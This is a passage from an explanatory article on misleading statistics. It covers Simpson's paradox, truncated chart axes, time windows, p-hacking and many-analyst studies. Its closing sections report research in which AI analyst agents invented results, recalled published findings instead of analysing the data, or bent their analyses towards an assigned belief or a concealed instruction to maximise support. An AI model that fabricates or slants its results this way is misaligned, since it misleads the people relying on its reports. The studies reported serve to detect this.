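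The six largest departments show the pattern. The admission rates come from the University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, an extract from a statistics textbook.

| Department | Women admitted | Men admitted | Women applying | Men applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 62% | 108 | 825 |
| B | 68% | 63% | 25 | 560 |
| C | 34% | 37% | 593 | 325 |
| D | 35% | 33% | 375 | 417 |
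| E | 24% | 28% | 393 | 191 |
| F | 7% | 6% | 341 | 373 |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments. But 51% of the men had applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, compared with 7% of the women. Across the university, women also tended to apply to departments with lower admission rates. XYZ Homework's *The cautionary tale of Simpson's paradox* redraws the 1975 paper's chart of 85 departments. The chart's fitted line falls from an admission rate of about 57% in departments with no female applicants to about 14% where 80% of applicants were women.

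The textbook extract weights each department by its total number of applicants, men and women together, which gives admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women. Almost all of this gap comes from department A. Without it, both rates would be about 33%. "No sign of bias against women in most large departments" is therefore a safer summary than "bias in favour of women", although Bickel and his co-authors did find a small bias in women's favour across the university.

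They concluded that admissions committees had on the whole been fair, and that upbringing and schooling had steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields. The department figures are good evidence against the simplest accusation, that committees everywhere were turning women away. They are weaker evidence that the committees were fair, because they don't cover applicants' qualifications. If the women who applied to a department were better qualified than the men, equal admission rates could indicate discrimination.

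The figures also don't show why women applied to the departments they did. Their schooling may be the reason, but some departments may have had a reputation for treating women badly, and the university would be at fault for that.

Under Pearl's rule, the choice of department is a consequence of sex rather than a common cause of sex and admission, since being a woman can affect where someone applies but not the other way round. The overall admission rates of 35% for women and 44% for men are therefore a legitimate answer to whether women who applied to Berkeley were less likely to get in. The department figures answer the narrower question of how committees treated the applications they received. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) compares several causal definitions of fairness on the same data, because correlations alone don't reliably show which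 definitions a university has met.

### Covid deaths in Italy and China

Age played a similar role early in the pandemic. *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates* (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2020) compared the share of confirmed cases that ended in death in China up to 17 February 2020 with the share in Italy up to 9 March.

| Age | Italy | China |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 1 of 1,785 (0.1%) | 64 of 20,755 (0.3%) |
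| 50–59 | 3 of 1,453 (0.2%) | 130 of 10,008 (1.3%) |
| 60–69 | 37 of 1,471 (2.5%) | 309 of 8,583 (3.6%) |
| 70–79 | 114 of 1,785 (6.4%) | 312 of 3,918 (8.0%) |
| 80 and over | 202 of 1,532 (13.2%) | 208 of 1,408 (14.8%) |
| All ages | 357 of 8,026 (4.4%) | 1,023 of 44,672 (2.3%) |

Italy's Covid-19 case fatality rate was lower than China's in every age group but nearly twice as high overall, because 60% of Italy's confirmed cases were in people aged 60 or over, compared with 31% of China's.

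Von Kügelgen and colleagues treat age as a consequence of country, since where an outbreak happens affects who catches the disease. They then separate the total difference of 2.2 percentage points into two parts. If China had kept its own age mix but had Italy's death rate at each age, its overall rate would have fallen by 0.8 points (the direct effect). If it had kept its own death rates but had Italy's age mix, its overall rate would have risen by 3.3 points (the indirect effect). The two parts add up to 2.5 points rather than 2.2 because the gap in death rates between the countries varies with age.

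A 55-year-old wondering where it was safer to fall ill would need the death rate for people in their fifties. An official estimating how many of the country's confirmed patients would die would need the overall rate. Both figures depend on who got tested, so neither shows which country treated its patients better. On the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship where almost everyone was tested, about half of the 619 cases had no symptoms, so the death rate looked low. A country that tests only the very sick will have a high death rate at every age.

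Italy's advantage within age groups soon disappeared as well, and by mid-March, when hospitals in the north were reportedly close to collapse, the direct effect had changed sign. Part of the early advantage may have been an illusion, because many patients in the 9 March figures had only just fallen ill and some would die later.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also compared 11 countries and the cruise ship with one another, making 132 ordered pairs. In 64 of these pairs, the direct and indirect effects had opposite signs. That doesn't always produce a full reversal, but it means that ranking countries by total death rate was often a poor guide to how well they were coping.

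### Vaccines in Israel

On 15 August 2021, nearly 60% of the patients in Israeli hospitals with Covid were fully vaccinated. Devlin's *How do we help people understand statistics that matter to them* recounts how journalists and commentators took this to mean that the vaccine had become much weaker. Part of their mistake was to overlook that almost 80% of Israelis over 12 had been vaccinated, so vaccinated people could make up a large share of patients even if the vaccine worked well. After allowing for this, severe cases were still 3.1 times as common among unvaccinated people, according to Lead Stories' *Fact Check Israel Stats Do Not Show COVID Vaccine Are Ineffective* (2021).

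A ratio of 3.1 means that the vaccine prevented about two-thirds of severe cases. Morris (2021), in *What do new Israeli data say about effect of vaccines & boosters*, puts its effectiveness at 67.5% overall, but 91.8% among people under 50 and 85.2% among people over 50. The overall figure is lower than both because older people are far more likely to become severely ill and were also more likely to be vaccinated (90%, compared with 73% of younger people). The vaccine appears to work in both age groups and overall, so this is not a full reversal, but the total makes it look much less effective than it was.

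Splitting by age was right here because age was a common cause of vaccination and illness. Pearl's rule doesn't determine how finely to split. Morris later analysed deaths between 10 August and 8 September, when some people had also received a booster dose, and the estimates depended heavily on the grouping.

| People included | Effectiveness against death, vaccinated without a booster | Effectiveness against death, boosted |
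|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 14% | 14% |
| Everyone aged 12 or over | 69% | 69% |
| Over 60 | 68% | 94% |
| Under 60, including children | 67% | 63% |
| Aged 12 to 60 | 89% | 88% |

The largest distortion came from children under 12, who could not yet get the vaccine and hardly ever died of Covid. They made up about two-thirds of the unvaccinated people under 60, so including them made being unvaccinated look much safer than it was for an adult.

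Morris suspects that the 88% is still too low, because most boosted people under 60 were in their forties and fifties and so had a higher risk than the unvaccinated people in the same row. Narrower age groups would make the comparison fairer but the estimates less certain, because each group would have less data and only one boosted person under 60 had died. In addition, many unvaccinated people had already had Covid, which gave them some protection and made the vaccine look less effective.

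### Disagreements about the rule

Lindley and Novick showed in 1981 that, with identical figures, the total can be the right guide in one situation and the subgroups in another. According to Pearl, they explained this without mentioning causes, which they thought nobody had defined well enough. They asked instead whether a new patient was exchangeable with the patients in a table, meaning they could be treated as members of the same group. Pearl replies that people need causal knowledge to judge who is exchangeable with whom, and reports that Lindley later regretted avoiding causal language.

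Dong, Cai and Zhao object that the paradox can arise in causal cases without confounding, where no common cause distorts the comparison. The blood pressure version of the invented trial is such a case, though Pearl's rule still gives an answer there, which is to use the total. They credit earlier writers with the more limited challenge that some cases need no causal analysis at all. Someone who only wants to describe last year's kidney operations would find the same reversal without asking what would happen under a different policy. Their point is true, but it matters less to a patient choosing an operation, who needs to know what would happen.

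The more serious difficulty is that a presenter must decide what causes what before applying Pearl's rule, and in the invented trial the data fitted two opposite accounts equally well. An unmeasured common cause can also make both tables wrong. Bottou gives the example of an experienced surgeon, whose availability could affect both which operation a patient had and how well it went. Accounting for this might reverse the kidney stone result again, but nobody can tell from the published figures whether it would.

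Pearl accepts this, and describes how adjusting for one factor after another can reverse a result repeatedly. In an invented example, students who smoke get higher grades than non-smokers overall, lower grades than non-smokers of the same age, and higher grades than non-smokers of the same age and parental income. Adjusting for everything that happened before the treatment can also mislead. If two unrelated factors both affect some earlier event, comparing only people who experienced that event can create a link between the factors.

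Pearl nevertheless considers the paradox resolved. His 2016 blog post, *Simpson's Paradox*, responds to four more papers about it. The mathematics does seem settled, because anyone who knows the causal structure can work out whether to use the total, the subgroups or neither. In most real cases, though, the causal structure is still an open question.

### When the presenter chooses the groups

A company that sells keyhole instruments could truthfully advertise a success rate of 83%, against 78% for open surgery. A clinic that specialises in open surgery could use the same 700 operations to reply, also truthfully, that its method does better for both small and large stones. Likewise, an opponent of vaccination could quote the 14% figure from the Israeli deaths, and a booster campaign could quote the 94% figure.

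A presenter who sees the data first can try one grouping after another until one gives the preferred answer. Analysts have similar freedom when they choose which variables to control for in a statistical model.

A reader given a total should ask for the counts in each group, since percentages alone don't show how much the mix of groups differed. With the counts, the reader can recalculate both totals using the same weights, as in the kidney stone example. A reader given only subgroup results should ask for the total and check whether the presenter chose the groups before seeing the results.

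It helps to ask how people came to receive each treatment, and whether the treatment could have changed which subgroup they ended up in. If doctors chose the treatment, the reader should find out what they based the choice on and look for results split by that factor. If a large trial assigned patients at random, both treatments will have had a similar mix of patients, so the overall results are a fair comparison.

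## Truncated axes and other chart choices

Presenters can also make a difference look larger or smaller by how they draw it. Readers of a bar chart compare the heights of the bars, which are proportional to the values only if the axis starts at zero. A truncated axis starts higher. Suppose one hospital scores 82 out of 100 in a patient survey and another scores 86. On an axis that starts at 80, the second hospital's bar is three times as tall as the first's (6 units against 2), although its score is only 4.9% higher.

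Edward Tufte's book *The Visual Display of Quantitative Information* (1983) introduced the lie factor, which measures this distortion by dividing the percentage change in the drawing by the percentage change in the data.

Change in the drawing: (6 − 2) ÷ 2 = 200%

Change in the data: (86 − 82) ÷ 82 = 4.9%

Lie factor: 200 ÷ 4.9 ≈ 41

A bar chart that starts at zero has a lie factor of 1. If the first value is *a* and the axis starts at *t*, the lie factor is *a* ÷ (*a* − *t*). In the hospital chart, *a* is 82 and *t* is 80, so the lie factor is 41. The second value cancels out, so the distortion depends only on the first value and where the axis starts. The lie factor rises as the start of the axis gets closer to the first value. It would be 2 if the hospital chart started at 41, and 82 if it started at 81.

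*Truncating the Y-Axis*, by Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, reproduces a Fox News chart about the expiry of the Bush tax cuts, which compared tax rates of 35% and 39.6% on an axis starting at 34%. The bar for the higher rate was more than five times as tall as the other, although the rate was only 13% higher, giving the chart a lie factor of 35.

### How readers respond

The lie factor describes a drawing, and readers who check the axis might not be misled by the distortion. *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Restrepo and Stanley, 2019) reports five studies of how people judge differences in bar charts. Truncation made the differences seem larger to 83.5% of participants, and the effect persisted after the researchers taught people about it. Graph literacy did not predict how strongly truncation affected them. Doctoral students in both the humanities and quantitative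 fields were susceptible, though those in quantitative fields were slightly less so when they had no warning.

The 83.5% is a share of people, so it does not show how far each person's judgement moved. An experiment by Pandey and colleagues (2015) gives a better idea of the size of that shift. It tested several distortions, including truncated and inverted axes. Ritchie, Wigdor and Chevalier (2019) repeated the truncation test online in *A Lie Reveals the Truth*. Participants saw a bar chart and rated how much better access to safe drinking water was in one invented town than in another, from 1 (slightly better) to 5 (substantially better). The average rating was 1.6 with a full axis and 2.8 with a truncated one.

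Ritchie and colleagues also found that people familiar with charts gave lower ratings, which seems to contradict the result on graph literacy. But the researchers pooled the ratings of all versions of the chart, including the one with a full axis, so experienced readers may have rated every version lower.

Correll and colleagues tested the effect of truncating the axis by showing 40 people 48 charts each, some with bars and some with lines. Starting the axis at 25% instead of zero raised the perceived size of a difference by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and bars and lines did not differ significantly. This is evidence against the view, held by many designers, that truncation is harmless in a line chart because readers look at the slope of a line rather than its height above the axis.

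### Warnings and corrections

Common advice is to mark a truncated axis with a visible break. In a second experiment, Correll and colleagues compared ordinary truncated bars with bars that had a break near the bottom and bars that faded out. Neither the break nor the fade significantly reduced the exaggeration. The result was close to the threshold for significance, and with only 32 participants the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

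Showing readers the full chart works better. Ritchie and colleagues let some participants switch between the truncated and full versions. Those who saw the truncated chart first gave an average rating of 1.9, not significantly different from people who saw only the full chart. Those who saw the full chart first gave an average of 2.1, which was not a statistically significant improvement on the truncated chart alone. The researchers had expected the opposite because they thought an accurate first impression would protect people.

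According to Leiden University's *Misleading bar and pie charts*, Wijnker and colleagues tested four ways to correct a misleading chart in a Dutch experiment, and putting an accurate chart next to it worked best. The others added a visual cue or a written warning to the misleading chart.

The 441 participants rated differences on a scale from 0 to 100, and the corrections lowered their ratings of the same misleading charts by 12 points on average. A week later, their ratings of those charts were only 6 points lower than at first, and it no longer mattered which correction they had seen. The corrections also did little to protect people from new misleading charts. Before the corrections, people rated the differences in truncated charts about 32 points higher than others rated the same differences on a full axis, and with new charts the gap was still 28 points. The experiment had no group without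 a correction, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

### When zero is the wrong baseline

Starting every axis at zero, as Huff recommended, avoids the exaggeration that truncated axes can cause, but it can also make important changes hard to see. A well-known example is a chart of average global temperature that the magazine *National Review* tweeted in 2015. Its axis ran from −10°F to 110°F, which made a century of warming look like a flat line. A rise from 57°F to 59°F would take up less than 2% of the chart's height, compared with 40% on an axis from 55°F to 60°F.

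Zero degrees Fahrenheit is an arbitrary point, so a chart of Fahrenheit temperatures doesn't have a meaningful lie factor. A rise from 57°F to 59°F is 3.5%, but the same rise in Celsius, from 13.9°C to 15°C, is 8%. A percentage change makes sense only when zero means none of the thing being measured.

Zero can also be a poor baseline for quantities that have a true zero. A small fall in a share price can cost investors a lot of money, and a small rise in carbon dioxide can affect the climate. Tufte advises using a baseline that shows the data in a time series, even if this leaves out zero. The journalist Chad Skelton, quoted by Correll and colleagues, is stricter and thinks most line charts should start at zero unless zero is arbitrary or a small but important change would be hard to see. Correll, writing for Tableau (2020), calls people who never allow truncation "Anathemists" and those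 who allow it only outside bar charts "Line Chart Exceptionists". In his own experiments, truncation exaggerated differences about equally in bar and line charts, which gives the exceptionists little support.

Witt (2019), in *Graph Construction*, recommends centring the axis on the average and making it about 1.5 standard deviations long, whether or not that range includes zero, so that the difference looks as big as the effect is. The standard deviation measures how much individuals vary. Psychology researchers often express an effect in the same unit by dividing the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, and by convention a result of 0.8 is a big effect.

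Suppose test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and two groups average 50 and 42, which is a big effect. On an axis from 0 to 100, the gap takes up 8% of the height. On Witt's axis, which is 15 points long, it takes up 53%. An axis that ran only from the lower average to the higher one would make any gap fill the chart, even a gap of one point.

In five small experiments, Witt asked students to classify the effects shown in charts with different axis ranges. When the axis showed the full range, they called 86% of the effects small or non-existent. With the shortest possible axis, they called 49% of them big, even though the real effects ran from very small to big. Students were more accurate and less biased when the axis spanned one to two standard deviations.

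The rule works less well when an effect matters for reasons other than its size relative to individual variation. The imaginary drug that lowers the risk of death from 0.2% to 0.1% has an effect of only about 0.02 standard deviations, so the difference would be nearly invisible on Witt's axis, although the drug saves lives. Witt accepts that the rule does not suit fields in which the standard deviation is irrelevant, and considers its use in bar charts debatable. In a bar chart whose axis starts at 50%, a score of 70% looks twice as large as a score of 60%.

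### Reading a value and judging a difference

Truncation has little effect on some tasks. In *To Cut or Not To Cut?*, Long and Kay (2024) gave 122 people bar charts of a company's monthly profits in two years. People judged which of two months had the larger gap between the years about equally well with full and truncated axes, as expected, because truncation stretches every gap by the same factor. People who estimated a single gap were also fairly accurate, and got it exactly right about half the time.

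Truncating a bar chart's vertical axis can reverse the apparent order of percentage changes. Suppose profits rise from 60 to 75 in April, a 25% increase, and from 50 to 60 in May, a 20% increase. If the axis starts at 40, the bar heights increase by 75% for April and 100% for May, so May's increase looks larger.

| | April | May |
|---|---|---|
| Actual increase | 25% | 20% |
| Increase in bar height, axis starting at 20 | 38% | 33% |
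| Increase in bar height, axis starting at 45 | 100% | 200% |

April stays ahead if the axis starts below 30, but May looks better if it starts between 30 and 50. When truncation reversed the order in this way, people were about 12.5 percentage points less likely to pick the month with the larger percentage change. They did about as well as with a full axis when truncation preserved the order.

These results fit with the earlier experiments because the researchers asked different questions. Long and Kay's questions had right answers, which people could work out from the axis. Yang, Ritchie, Correll and their colleagues asked how large a difference seemed. Correll and colleagues asked both kinds of question in a third experiment, in which 25 people typed in the values of the bars and then rated how quickly the values were changing. Truncation did not make the typed values overstate the change,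 but it still raised the ratings. A reader can therefore know that two hospitals scored 82 and 86 and still think that one is much better.

How large a difference should look in a chart often depends on the decision the reader is making. Correll and colleagues conclude that nobody can sort charts into honest and dishonest ones because there is no general standard for that, which is true of a chart considered by itself. But when hospital scores usually move by five points from year to year, a chart that makes a four-point difference look worth travelling 50 miles for misleads patients. If a hospital loses funding when its score falls below 85, a chart that starts at zero and makes scores on either side of 85 look alike hides a difference that affects funding.

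### Other distortions

In *Various Misleading Visual Features in Misleading Graphs* (2024), Rho, Rau and colleagues compared 14 kinds of misleading graph with ordinary graphs of the same data. They analysed answers from 68 students and reported how much each distortion reduced the odds of a correct answer. The last column of this table shows what each odds ratio would mean if 90% of people answered correctly with the ordinary graph.

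| Distortion | Odds ratio | Correct answers, if 90% with an ordinary graph |
|---|---|---|
| Line graph with unevenly spaced dates | 15.4 | 37% |
| Line graph with an upside-down vertical axis | 7.1 | 56% |
| Line graph with two vertical axes | 6.3 | 59% |
| Pie chart with a 3D effect | 4.2 | 68% |
| Scatter plot with a logarithmic axis | 2.9 | 76% |
| Line graph with a truncated axis | 1.5 | 86% |
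| Bar graph with a truncated axis | 1.4 | 86% |

Rho and colleagues describe answers to the worst graphs as "six to 15 times less accurate", which treats odds as probabilities. The ranking is also rough, because some questions asked for a typed estimate while others were multiple choice and included an option that matched the misleading reading. Truncation ranks near the bottom partly because the study tested whether people could extract information from a graph, not how large a difference felt to them.

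Dates that are unevenly spaced or out of order mislead because readers assume time runs steadily from left to right. *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals* (2025) reproduces a chart of Covid cases in five counties with bars sorted by number of cases instead of by date, which made cases appear to be falling steadily.

A presenter can make unrelated trends look connected by plotting them on two vertical axes with different scales. For example, ice cream sales might rise steadily from 100 to 110 while drownings rise steadily from 20 to 40. If each axis runs from its series' lowest value to its highest, the two lines coincide, even though sales rose by 10% and drownings doubled.

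On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. This is useful early in an epidemic, when a straight line shows that cases are growing at a constant percentage rate. A reader who mistakes the axis for a linear one will underestimate how fast the numbers are rising. A logarithmic axis also has no zero, so the rule that an axis should start at zero can't apply.

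Charts that use area can also exaggerate differences. If a designer shows a doubling by drawing a picture twice as wide and twice as tall, its area is four times as large. The area has grown by 300% and the data by 100%, which gives a lie factor of 3. Tilting a pie chart in 3D makes the slices at the front look bigger. Maps that colour whole regions give large, thinly populated areas more space than crowded cities, which can make an election look lopsided. Mapmakers can instead scale each region by its population, but Ritchie and colleagues point out that this makes the regions harder to recognise.

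### The GPT-5 launch charts

OpenAI's August 2025 livestream launching GPT-5 included charts with bar heights that did not match their labels. According to FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025), a bar labelled 69.1% was the same height as one labelled 30.8%, and a bar labelled 52.8% was taller than both. The 52.8% bar showed a GPT-5 score, so the chart made the new model look better than an older one that had scored higher.

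The data rise by 124%, from 30.8% to 69.1%, but the bars are the same height, so the lie factor is zero. Truncating the axis cannot produce this fault, because it always leaves the larger value with the taller bar. Anyone who compared the labels with the bars could see the mistake, whereas a truncated chart can look consistent even to a careful reader.

A chart about deception had a similar mismatch, with a bar labelled 50.0 shorter than one labelled 47.4, but the error may have been in the numbers rather than the bars. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said one slide had accurate numbers but wrong bars, and another had wrong numbers. If he meant the deception chart by the second, it gave a false figure rather than presenting accurate figures misleadingly.

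Futurism's *Off the Charts* reported that OpenAI apologised for an "unintentional chart crime" and corrected the charts in its blog post. The error was so easy to spot that it seems unlikely to have been deliberate. FlowingData notes that the company did not say whether ChatGPT had made the charts.

### Time windows and missing comparisons

The choice of start and end dates can make a chart misleading even if it is otherwise well designed. Suppose a city has 400 burglaries in 2021, 250 in 2022, 300 in 2023 and 350 in 2024. The mayor can start the chart in 2021 and report a fall of 12.5%, while an opponent can start it in 2022 and report a rise of 40%. A chart that starts at the lowest point in a series cannot show an overall fall. An investment fund can choose dates in the same way when it advertises its returns.

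A chart can reasonably cover a short period when something other than the result determines that period, such as the date a policy began. Even then, readers need some earlier data to judge whether the trend had already started.

*Misleading Beyond Visual Tricks* (Lisnic, Polychronis and colleagues, 2023) examined how people misled others with charts, using 9,958 English-language Twitter posts from May 2020 to September 2021 that contained charts about Covid. Truncated axes and other breaches of design rules were rare, and about as common in neutral posts as in posts that supported misinformation. Over half of the posts reused charts from reputable sources, such as government agencies.

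*How People Actually Lie With Charts* (Visualization Design Lab, 2023), the researchers' summary of their study, reports that 84% of the posts that interpreted a chart were misleading, and only 11% of those misleading posts broke a common design rule. One post compared American COVID-19 cases from early July to mid-August 2020, before vaccination began, with cases over the same weeks in 2021. Cases were higher in 2021, so the post's author suggested that the vaccines had failed. The comparison left out a large drop in cases in spring 2021.

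The 84% depends on a strict definition, because the researchers counted any post with an unsupported assertion or a logical fallacy as misleading. The 11% is better evidence about design rules, since it shows that checking axes would have missed most of these posts. The researchers add that visual tricks fooled the person posting the chart in less than 1% of cases, but this does not show how many readers such tricks fooled.

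Studies of charts that people have already complained about suggest the opposite, that most misleading charts are badly drawn. Lisnic and colleagues cite a collection of 1,143 charts labelled as misleading, of which only 7% were faithfully drawn. But people probably label a chart as misleading when they can see something wrong with it, so such collections will contain few well-drawn charts used to support bad arguments. Readers do sometimes notice bad arguments, though. *‘Yeah, this graph doesn't show that’* (Lisnic, Lex and Kogan, 2024) found that misleading posts drew more replies pointing out errors of interpretation than accurate posts did.

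Leaving out comparisons can have the same effect as choosing a convenient time window. In *Guardrail Selection in Line Charts to Contextualize Persuasive Visualizations*, Nadib, Kogan and colleagues (2026) showed 487 people charts that each covered one country's Covid infections or one company's share price. The countries had more infections per head than about 65% of others, but were captioned as having some of the most effective policies. The shares had outperformed only about 35% of the market, but were captioned as some of the best investments.

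Some of the charts also included five grey lines for comparison. With these lines, people estimated the country's or share's rank more accurately, by an average of 5.3 percentile points for Covid and 3.3 for shares. They also trusted the charts slightly more, even though the captions were still exaggerated. Adding context therefore does not necessarily make readers more sceptical of a chart's claim.

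Comparison lines that represented the whole range of the data improved people's estimates, but lines for similar countries, picked by a language model, made estimates of a country's rank worse than no comparison at all. Yet when people chose the most useful chart, similar countries or companies were about as popular as examples from across the whole range. A health minister may have good reason to compare a country with its neighbours, but a chart of neighbours alone cannot show whether the whole region did badly.

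## Different analyses of the same data

Two careful analysts can get different answers from the same data. Suppose the analyst of a drug trial must decide whether to include patients who stopped taking the drug, whether to adjust for age, and whether to count all deaths or only deaths from the disease. With two reasonable options for each decision, there are 2 × 2 × 2, or 8, possible analyses. With ten such decisions, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible analyses.

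Researchers call this range of defensible choices analytic flexibility. A presenter who reports only one of the 1,024 analyses may mislead readers even if the figure is calculated correctly, because readers can't tell how many of the others lead to a different conclusion.

### False positives

Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability that chance would produce a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. A single test of a useless drug therefore has a 5% chance of giving a false positive. If an analyst runs 20 independent tests of such a drug, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

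| Independent tests | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

Tests are independent if, for example, each uses a different set of patients. Twenty analyses of one trial use mostly the same patients, so they tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose they fall into four groups of five, and the analyses within a group always agree. The twenty analyses then amount to only four independent tests, and the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%.

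Correlation between analyses makes false positives occur together, although the average is still one per 20 analyses. In this example, a useless drug would produce no significant results 81% of the time and at least five the rest of the time. A presenter who says that five analyses confirmed the benefit may therefore have little more evidence than one analysis would provide.

### Searching and forking paths

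*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) simulated experiments with no real effect. Analysts who could choose between two related outcomes, or average them, got a significant result 9.5% of the time instead of 5%. If they could also add participants after looking at the results, adjust for sex and drop one of the experimental conditions, the rate rose to 61%.

P-hacking means trying analyses until one is significant and reporting only that one. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes it as the work of an opportunistic researcher, but Simmons and his co-authors thought much of it happened in good faith, because people easily persuade themselves that the analysis that worked was the right one.

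Gelman and Loken (2013) pointed out that an analyst can have the same problem after running only one test. They called this the garden of forking paths. Suppose an analyst notices in the data from a trial of a useless drug that the treated and untreated men differ more than the treated and untreated women, and tests the difference among men. If the women had differed more, the analyst would have tested the women. The result is significant whenever either test would have been, so the chance of a false positive is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, even though the analyst can truthfully report only one test.

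Hiding failed analyses to give a false impression is paltering. An analyst on a forking path does not intend to mislead and may not realise that the data influenced the choice of analysis. Fixing the analysis plan before seeing the data guards against both problems.

### Studies with many human analysts

In a many-analysts study, independent analysts test the same hypothesis on the same data. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes the best-known one, in which Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they were, and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds). The count of 20 to 9 exaggerates the teams' disagreement, because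 two teams with almost the same estimate can fall on opposite sides of the 5% significance threshold.

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams brain scans of 108 people making decisions about gambles, a dataset described in *fMRI data of mixed gambles*. Each team answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether a particular brain region was active. No two teams prepared the scans in the same way, according to *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*. *The Failure of Blobology* reports that 84% of teams answered yes to one question, about 6% to each of three others, and between 20% and 37% to each of the remaining five. On average, about 20% of teams disagreed with the majority. The article adds that requiring a yes-or-no answer caused some of the disagreement.

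*fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, a later study of a different brain-imaging method, found more agreement on some questions. At least 80% of its 38 groups agreed on five of seven hypotheses about one dataset. But agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and most groups rejected some hypotheses the researchers had expected to be true.

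Breznau and colleagues (2022) recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* calls the variation in their results a "hidden universe of uncertainty". Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, examined a random sample of 20 of the teams. In the average team, 22% of estimates were significantly negative, 19% significantly positive and 59% neither. Teams' conclusions also followed only loosely from their results, since the share of supportive tests explained about a third of the variation in those conclusions.

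The first analyses of the football and immigration studies found little connection between what researchers believed beforehand and what they reported. Borjas and Breznau (2026) re-examined the immigration study and found one. Among 42 teams with a clear view on immigration, those opposed to it tended to report that it lowered support for welfare, and those in favour tended to report the opposite. But the researchers' beliefs were not randomly assigned, so the teams may also have differed in training or discipline.

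### Different questions

Engzell (2023) objects in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* that the immigration study tested several hypotheses. Teams could choose between two main measures of immigration and six areas of policy, such as pensions, healthcare and unemployment benefits. That gives 12 different questions before anyone makes a statistical choice, and there is no reason to expect them all to have the same answer.

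Breznau and Rinke (2023) answer in *Reply to Engzell* that they wanted to recreate a common situation, in which researchers have a broad claim and some data that seem suitable for testing it. They were not looking for the best test of the hypothesis. This is a reasonable defence, but Engzell's objection still changes what the results mean. If one team finds that immigration lowers support for unemployment benefits and another finds that it does not affect support for pensions, both may be right, and the reader is misled only if both teams report a finding about "social policy".

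In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 AI agents examine ten years of trading in a fund that tracks the American stock market. One task was to estimate how fast trading volume was changing. The middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year, but 95% of the variation came from whether an agent measured volume in dollars or in shares. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half spanned no more than 0.25 points. The fund's share price rose a great deal over the decade, so dollar volume was bound to grow faster than the number of shares traded, and a fund manager could truthfully quote either figure.

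### AI analysts told what to look for

Bertran and colleagues tried to remove this source of disagreement by telling every analyst which quantity to estimate. They ran AI analysts 4,946 times on three datasets: the football data, a randomised trial of whether AI tools slow programmers down, and American survey data on television news and political views. The analysts used four language models and five sets of instructions, or personas. Each analyst cleaned the data, chose a method, wrote a report and stated whether the results supported the hypothesis.

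A separate AI auditor then read the full record of each run, including the code and its output. In pilot runs, some analysts had invented results, and others had recalled the published findings of the football study without analysing the data. The auditor scored each run on 13 aspects, such as whether the analyst had estimated the right quantity, and approved 3,303 runs (67%).

| Persona | Instruction | Runs rejected |
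|---|---|---|
| Negative | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Standard | No opinion | 23% |
| Positive | The hypothesis is true | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| Strong confirmation-seeking | Maximise the support, by whatever method, and don't mention this in the report | 57% |

The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between the negative and the strong confirmation-seeking personas by 34 percentage points on the television data and 66 on the programming data. Auditing reduced the gap but did not eliminate it. On the television data, even the approved runs included both positive and negative estimates of the effect.

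The 34 to 66 points measure the effect of telling an analyst to search for support rather than to be sceptical, not the effect of belief alone. The difference between the negative and positive personas was modest, which fits the early findings about human researchers.

### AI analysts with opposing beliefs

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found much larger effects of belief. They chose four disputed questions: whether immigration affects support for welfare, whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass. For each question they wrote two opposing personas and gave each to 20 agents, for a total of 160 runs. Each persona was a short paragraph that stated a belief and told the agent to analyse the data rigorously, without asking for any particular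 result.

The opposing personas reached different conclusions on all four questions. Agents in favour of immigration tended to report that it raised support for welfare, and agents against it tended to report that it lowered support. Their average estimates of how much support changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point were 2.0 percentage points apart. That is 72% of the 2.8-point gap between human teams with opposing views.

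The agents' reports differed even more in how certain they appeared. A Z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. The gap in Z-statistics between the opposing agents was about nine times as large as the gap between the opposing human teams.

Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, which broke any real link with attitudes to welfare. The two personas still reached opposing conclusions, with a gap of 0.008. Since the shuffled data contained no effect, the agents' choices must have produced the disagreement.

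These results include only the reports that passed a review for major errors. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%), with similar pass rates for both sides of each question. Human experts with doctoral-level training in statistics assessed 40 of the reports, with three experts per report, and a majority passed 31 (78%).

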